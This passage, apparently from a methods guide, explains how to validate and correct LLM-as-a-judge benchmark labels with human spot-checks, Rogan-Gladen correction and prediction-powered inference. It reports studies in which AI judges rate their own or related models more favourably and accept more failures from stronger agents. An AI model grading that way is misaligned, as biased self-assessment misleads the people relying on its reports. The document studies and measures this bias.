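*Composition, Not Conversation* follows many of these rules. To check the majority verdicts of its eleven judges, the researchers drew 25 conversations from each of the 16 experimental conditions, rotating through the eleven models. Because the conditions were the same size, the sample was proportional and the results needed no weights.

Two annotators independently labelled every conversation. They saw the question, the reference answer and the whole conversation with its images, but not the judges' votes. The instructions covered likely disputes, for instance by counting partial answers as wrong. The annotators agreed on 97.5% of conversations and resolved the rest by discussion.

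| Label | Share matching the human verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority of eleven judges | 96.0% |
| Best single judge | 92.5% |
| Majority, where the judges were unanimous | 99.1% |
| Majority, where the judges were split | 94.8% |

The majority made 16 errors, compared with 30 for the best judge. The 99.1% figure for unanimous verdicts is much less certain than this lead. It is based on one error in about 111 conversations, so the true error rate could be as high as 5%.

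Nearly all the errors were on split items, whereas in the flattery example almost half are on unanimous ones. Eleven judges all agree less often than three would, so their agreement is stronger evidence that a label is right. The eleven judges also had a reference answer to compare with. A developer whose three judges rate flattery shouldn't expect 99% of their unanimous labels to be right.

The check supports the overall accuracy of the majority labels but not accuracy within each condition, since 25 conversations would contain about one error on average. It also covered only the eleven open models. The study's two proprietary models graded their own answers, and no human checked those grades.

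### Rechecking after a change

A spot-check's estimate applies only to the panel, rubric and collection of answers used in it. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new estimate, but can often reuse old human labels.

| What changed | Old human labels | New human work |
|---|---|---|
| A judge or its version | Still usable | None at first; run the new panel on the answers people have already checked |
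| The rubric | Out of date wherever the rule changed | Relabel the affected answers |
| The assistants or the kinds of request | Usable only for the old answers | Check a sample of the new answers |

If the developer changes the judges, each human-checked answer keeps its original weight, even if the votes on it go from unanimous to split, because the weight reflects the answer's chance of selection when the developer drew the sample. If the developer uses the checked answers to choose among several new panels, those answers become tuning data, and the final panel needs a new check on different answers.

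In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) rechecked an AI judge when the models under test changed. They asked models to write programs that predict risk, such as a child's risk of being reported to welfare services again. Families who received help after an earlier report may look low-risk in the records because the help worked. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each program accounted for this and rated the accompanying explanation.

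One author's labels for an initial set of 252 responses agreed well with the judge's, with a kappa of at least 0.8 on every measure. When Zhang and Coston added five newer models to the study, they kept the same judge and rubric but checked 105 more responses, which they chose before seeing any of the judge's labels. They also collected 45 unusual or difficult responses and reported them separately so they wouldn't distort the main result. They checked another 21 responses when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5.

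The judge and the author agreed on the main question, whether the program handled past decisions properly, for 104 of the 105 responses and all 21 of the later ones. They agreed less on whether the explanation acknowledged the problem, where kappa was only 0.53. Newer models acknowledged the problem far more often, which can lower kappa by itself, but the judge still disagreed with the author on ten responses.

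The judge also rated all 105 explanations as accurate descriptions of the program, including the three that the author found inaccurate. Raw agreement was therefore 102 out of 105, but kappa was 0. Three cases are too few to show how often the judge misses such errors, and the judge did catch some in the difficult sample. Zhang and Coston decided to keep the judge. The evidence supports that decision strongly for the main question but weakly for the accuracy of explanations, where people would have to check more responses that contain errors. The only human rater was an author, so the check can't separate the judge's mistakes from the author's.

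### Checklist

1. Write down the decision and the highest error rate it can tolerate.
2. Set aside all answers that helped to shape the rubric or choose the judges.
3. Recruit raters who fit the chosen human reference, including some who didn't write the rubric.
4. Give them the judges' rubric and material, but hide the votes, the panel label and the assistant's name. Rule out AI tools.
5. Have two people rate each answer separately, with a "cannot tell" option, and a third settle disagreements without seeing the panel's label.
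6. Sample unanimous and split answers at random, with extra checks for rare labels and for each assistant or kind of request that needs its own error rate.
7. Record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.
8. Fix the number of checks in advance, or use intervals designed for early stopping.
9. Publish the counts for each group, the direction of the errors, the interval and the number of undecided answers.
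10. Record the versions of the judges and rubric, and repeat the check when they, the assistants or the requests change.

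## How label errors change benchmark scores, and how to correct them

A spot-check shows roughly how many of the panel's labels are wrong, but the effect on the benchmark depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose that when users share their writing, assistant X flatters them in 40% of its answers and assistant Y in 50%. The table gives the rates a panel would report if it made different kinds of mistakes.

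| Panel's mistakes | X's measured rate | Y's measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Mislabels a random 10% of all answers | 42% | 50% |
| Labels 20% of honest answers as flattery | 52% | 60% |
| Labels 20% of X's honest answers as flattery, and makes no mistakes on Y's | 52% | 50% |

Random errors barely change either rate here, but they narrow the gap from 10 points to 8. Errors in one direction raise both rates by at least 10 points but don't change which is higher. If the panel makes those errors only on X's answers, perhaps because X writes more warmly, the order reverses. Collecting more answers makes the rates more precise but doesn't correct any of these errors.

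*Sensitivity* is the share of flattering answers that the panel labels as flattery, and *specificity* is the share of honest answers that it labels as honest. If both are the same for two assistants, then

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets, called *Youden's index*, is 0.8 in the second and third rows. If the panel's error rates differ between the assistants, there is also a second term. This term doesn't shrink when the assistants' true scores are close, so close comparisons are the easiest to get wrong.

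Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three AI judges assess code that 35 agents had written for 250 problems, and compared their verdicts with tests that show whether the code works. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed attempts and 69% of another's. On the same problems, all three judges tended to accept more failures from the more capable agents. They still ranked the agents fairly well overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79 against the tests, but were less reliable on close comparisons. After one update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but two judges reported clear improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In 60 comparisons between versions, the judges declared eight improvements that the tests couldn't establish, though they never confidently reversed a clear test result.

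### Four judges and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice that a health question lacks the information needed for a safe answer. It used 50 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with the second half of the user's last message removed. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as over-commitment if it answered confidently. Four models responded to the conversations and then judged all 200 responses, with agreement of 0.65 (Fleiss' kappa).

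Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the responses without knowing which model wrote them or how the judges had voted. One clinician accepted 52%, the other 70%, and Afrasyab 54%. The table compares the judges with the stricter clinician.

| Judge | Share accepted | Judge accepted, clinician rejected | Judge rejected, clinician accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
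| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 | 2 |

In 54 of the 61 disagreements, the judge was the more lenient rater. The problem remained even when all four judges accepted a response, since the stricter clinician rejected eight of those 31 responses.

Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient. The kappa between the two clinicians was just 0.47, and Afrasyab suggests that both may have had a defensible policy, one to ask before advising and the other to give conditional advice while admitting uncertainty. Benchmark designers have to choose between such policies before anyone can measure the judges' errors.

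Some of the cut prompts were also poor test items. Afrasyab found that of the 33 prompts behind the 50 responses, 14 were still answerable and seven were writing or administrative tasks. These flawed items don't explain the judges' leniency. The judges' acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of the majority of the three human raters across all responses, and 29 points higher for responses to clinical prompts that really did lack necessary information.

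The choice of judge also changed how safe each assistant appeared. This table gives over-commitment rates for all 200 responses, so lower is better.

| Assistant | Judged by GPT-5.5 | By Opus 4.8 | By Grok 4.3 | By Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

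GPT-5.5 ranks second of the four models by its own ratings and last by Gemini's. The other three judges put its over-commitment rate at 30% on average, 16 points above its own figure. Part of that gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found that GPT-5.5's own ratings gave it an advantage of 11 points, although this could be due to chance. The evidence that models rate themselves favorably is stronger for all four together. Of the 24 ways to pair the four assistants one-to-one with the four judges, the pairing of each model with itself showed the largest advantage (p = 0.04).

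The panel's ranking stayed the same when any one judge was dropped, so Afrasyab attributes the instability to GPT-5.5 judging itself. That explanation seems too narrow, because using Gemini as the only judge would also change the ranking.

### Judges and their relatives

Each company in the medical study supplied one model, which served as both assistant and judge, so the study can't separate a preference for a company's models from familiarity with one model's style. Han and Kim used three judges from Anthropic and compared all their judges' verdicts with users' votes. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own company's assistants over others by 13 to 19 points more than users did. Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, favoured its company's assistants by 14 points less than users did. GPT-6 Luna had no clear preference for OpenAI's assistants but scored Anthropic's about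 25 points higher than users did.

Li also found mixed results for agents that use websites. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. Judges favor related models often enough that it is worth testing for, but a developer can't assume the direction of the bias or correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

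Excluding the judge from each assistant's own company can hold assistants to different standards. In the medical study, GPT-5.5's panel would lose the most lenient judge and Grok 4.3's would lose the strictest. Excluding judges from every company whose models are under test avoids this.

The problem is worse when the panel's labels serve as an answer key. Suppose a developer tests three flattery detectors against a key for 1,000 answers, and 100 of its labels are wrong.

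| Detector | Truly correct | Errors shared with the key | Matches with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative of the panel | 900 | 80 | 960 |
| Unrelated, equally accurate | 900 | 20 | 840 |
| Unrelated, more accurate | 960 | 10 | 880 |

The relative wins because it shares most of the key's mistakes.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that label errors can completely reverse a benchmark's ranking of models. Suppose a model writes the key for yes/no questions, and every candidate is right wherever the key is right. The candidates then differ only on questions that the key gets wrong, where each correct answer is marked as an error, so the most accurate candidate comes last. Dorner and colleagues also tested a less extreme case, using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key to a multiple-choice benchmark. This put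 the ten best models badly out of order.

A benchmark should disclose whether people or models wrote its labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a model supplied 39 of its 54 code-quality labels, and that every agent and judge in the study came from one model family. This lets readers see that the agreement figures might partly reflect habits the models share.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

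If the developer knows the panel's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the measured rate to the true one. The panel's yes labels consist of the flattery it catches and the honest answers it mislabels:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

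true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that on a broader set of requests the panel labels 8% of X's answers and 12% of Y's as flattery, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. X's corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.57 = 8.8%, and Y's is (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.57 = 15.8%. X's rate hardly changes because, per 1,000 of its answers, the panel misses about 35 flattering ones and wrongly labels about 27 honest ones as flattery, so the errors nearly cancel. The gap between the assistants grows from 4 percentage points to 7.

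When flattery is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, X's corrected rate would be 5.5%. At 0.99 it would be 11.9%, and at 0.91 it would be negative. In real data from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the estimate of specificity came from only three labels.

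The interval around a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity from 70 human-labelled cases and its specificity from 94. For each bootstrap sample, the researchers resampled the papers and drew new values for both. They state the correction's main assumption, that both values stay constant across all 65,704 pairs the judge labelled.

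That assumption can fail when a developer compares assistants. Suppose the panel mistakes warmth for flattery more often with Y than with X, so its specificity is 0.97 for X but only 0.92 for Y. Y's true rate is then (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.52 = 7.7%, lower than X's. The panel wrongly put Y 4 points above X, and applying X's error rates to Y widened the gap to 7 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a set of biology questions on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw scores put it 12 or 13 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened the apparent gap to 22 or 33 points, with confidence intervals for the difference well below zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. In Li's study of coding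 agents, correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the panel's error rates to be the same for every assistant. It starts from the panel's rate over all answers and adds the average difference between human and panel labels in a random spot-check:

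estimate = panel's rate on all answers + (human rate in the check − panel's rate in the check)

Suppose the panel labels 12.0% of Y's 10,000 answers as flattery. People check a random 500 and find flattery in 40, or 8.0%, while the panel marked 63 of the same 500, or 12.6%. The corrected estimate of Y's flattery rate is 12.0 + 8.0 − 12.6 = 7.4%. If the developer checks some groups of answers more heavily than others, it has to weight both rates from the check by each group's share of the 10,000 answers.

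The panel can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose people and the panel both marked 25 of the 500 answers, people alone marked 15 and the panel alone marked 38. The standard error of the 7.4% is 1.4 points, but with the human labels alone it would be only 1.2. An improved version, PPI++, therefore gives the panel a weight w:

estimate = human rate in the check + w × (panel's rate on all answers − panel's rate in the check)

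Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 leaves out the panel. The best weight here is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 7.8% with a standard error of 1.1 points.

Each assistant needs its own spot-check, so this method takes more work than a shared correction. It also does not reliably correct scores from a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

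The same approach works for a detector's accuracy if "correct according to people" replaces the human label and "correct according to the key" replaces the panel's label. However, it corrects only the overall figure and leaves the wrong labels in the dataset.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that small errors in AI judges' scores can make a difference between groups look significant when human scores show no significant difference. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics and found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores on a random sample of 120 essays. But the judges scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 points too low, and a standard test on their scores found a significant difference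 between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of the human sample, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, about its intended false-positive rate.

### How many human labels a panel can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels, each human label used with the correction is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels without it, however many answers the AI judge rates. In the example with 500 checks, ρ² is about 0.20, so the panel makes those checks worth at most about 620.

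When a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the assistant's answers, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels. For example, suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. The judge's verdicts and the assistant's answers are both right 90% of the time. ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most as much precision as 180 human labels alone.

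The proof covers yes/no labels, random human checks and estimates that are right on average. It applies less strongly when judging is much easier than the task itself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant could make each human label as informative as up to four labels used without the judge. In tests on two benchmarks, though, each label was as informative as more than two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

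The condition is easy to meet when a property is rare. People found 92% of Y's answers honest, and the panel agreed with them on 89% of the checked answers, so the limit of two applies despite the seemingly high agreement. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2 and considers it worthwhile from about 0.4.

Li extends the result to comparisons between two versions of an agent on the same tasks. If the judge treats both versions alike and their results and the judge's errors vary equally, then

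saving for the difference = saving for one rate × (1 − r) / (1 − s)

The "saving" is the extra value per human label, r is the correlation between the two versions' true results, and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions usually succeed on many of the same tasks, so r is high. Suppose r is 0.5 and the judge's errors are unrelated (s = 0). A judge that makes 100 human labels as informative as 160 for estimating one version's success rate then makes them only as informative as 130 for estimating the difference between the two versions. For the web agents, the average figures were 164 and 130, although those judges didn't treat all agents alike. For the coding agents, the judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% when 80 tasks had correct labels from running tests.

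### Recomputing the ranking

A developer that has kept every vote can test, at no extra cost, how much a ranking depends on individual judges. It ranks the assistants using each judge's labels alone, then using the panel without each judge in turn, and lists the pairs of assistants whose order changes. It can do the same with each person's labels from the spot-check.

In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three people decided when an AI agent should act and when it should ask the user first. Using a different person's decisions as the reference changed Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score by up to 25.3 points. The rankings of the ten models stayed similar, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, so the benchmark supports claims about the models' order much better than claims about their exact scores.

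Judges can agree on a ranking that is wrong. Haiku and Flash-Lite came closest to users' rankings in Han and Kim's study, but of the 23 pairs of assistants that users had separated most clearly, both got the same one wrong. Requiring two judges to reach the same clear result settled only eight pairs when Luna was one of the judges, and one of those eight results was wrong. Comparing judges can show that one is unreliable, but people still have to determine which one.

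### What a benchmark should publish

Fiedler recommends reporting how the correction was made and how well the judge performs on each model, and weakening the claim when those figures are poor. For a benchmark with panel labels, the report should include:

- the panel's raw rate and the corrected rate for each assistant, and the method of correction
- the number of human labels for each assistant, how the developer chose the answers, and whether assistants share a correction
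- the panel's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant, with confidence intervals
- intervals for the rates and for the differences between assistants, with the sources of uncertainty they cover
- the rankings under each judge and each human annotator
- the company behind every judge and assistant, and any model that helped write the answer key
- every judge's vote and every human label, so that others can repeat the calculations

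The entry for assistant Y could read: "The panel labelled 12.0% of 10,000 answers as flattery. In a random check of 500, it identified 25 of the 40 flattering answers and mislabelled 38 of the 460 honest ones. The PPI++ corrected rate is 7.8% (95% interval 5.6% to 9.9%)."
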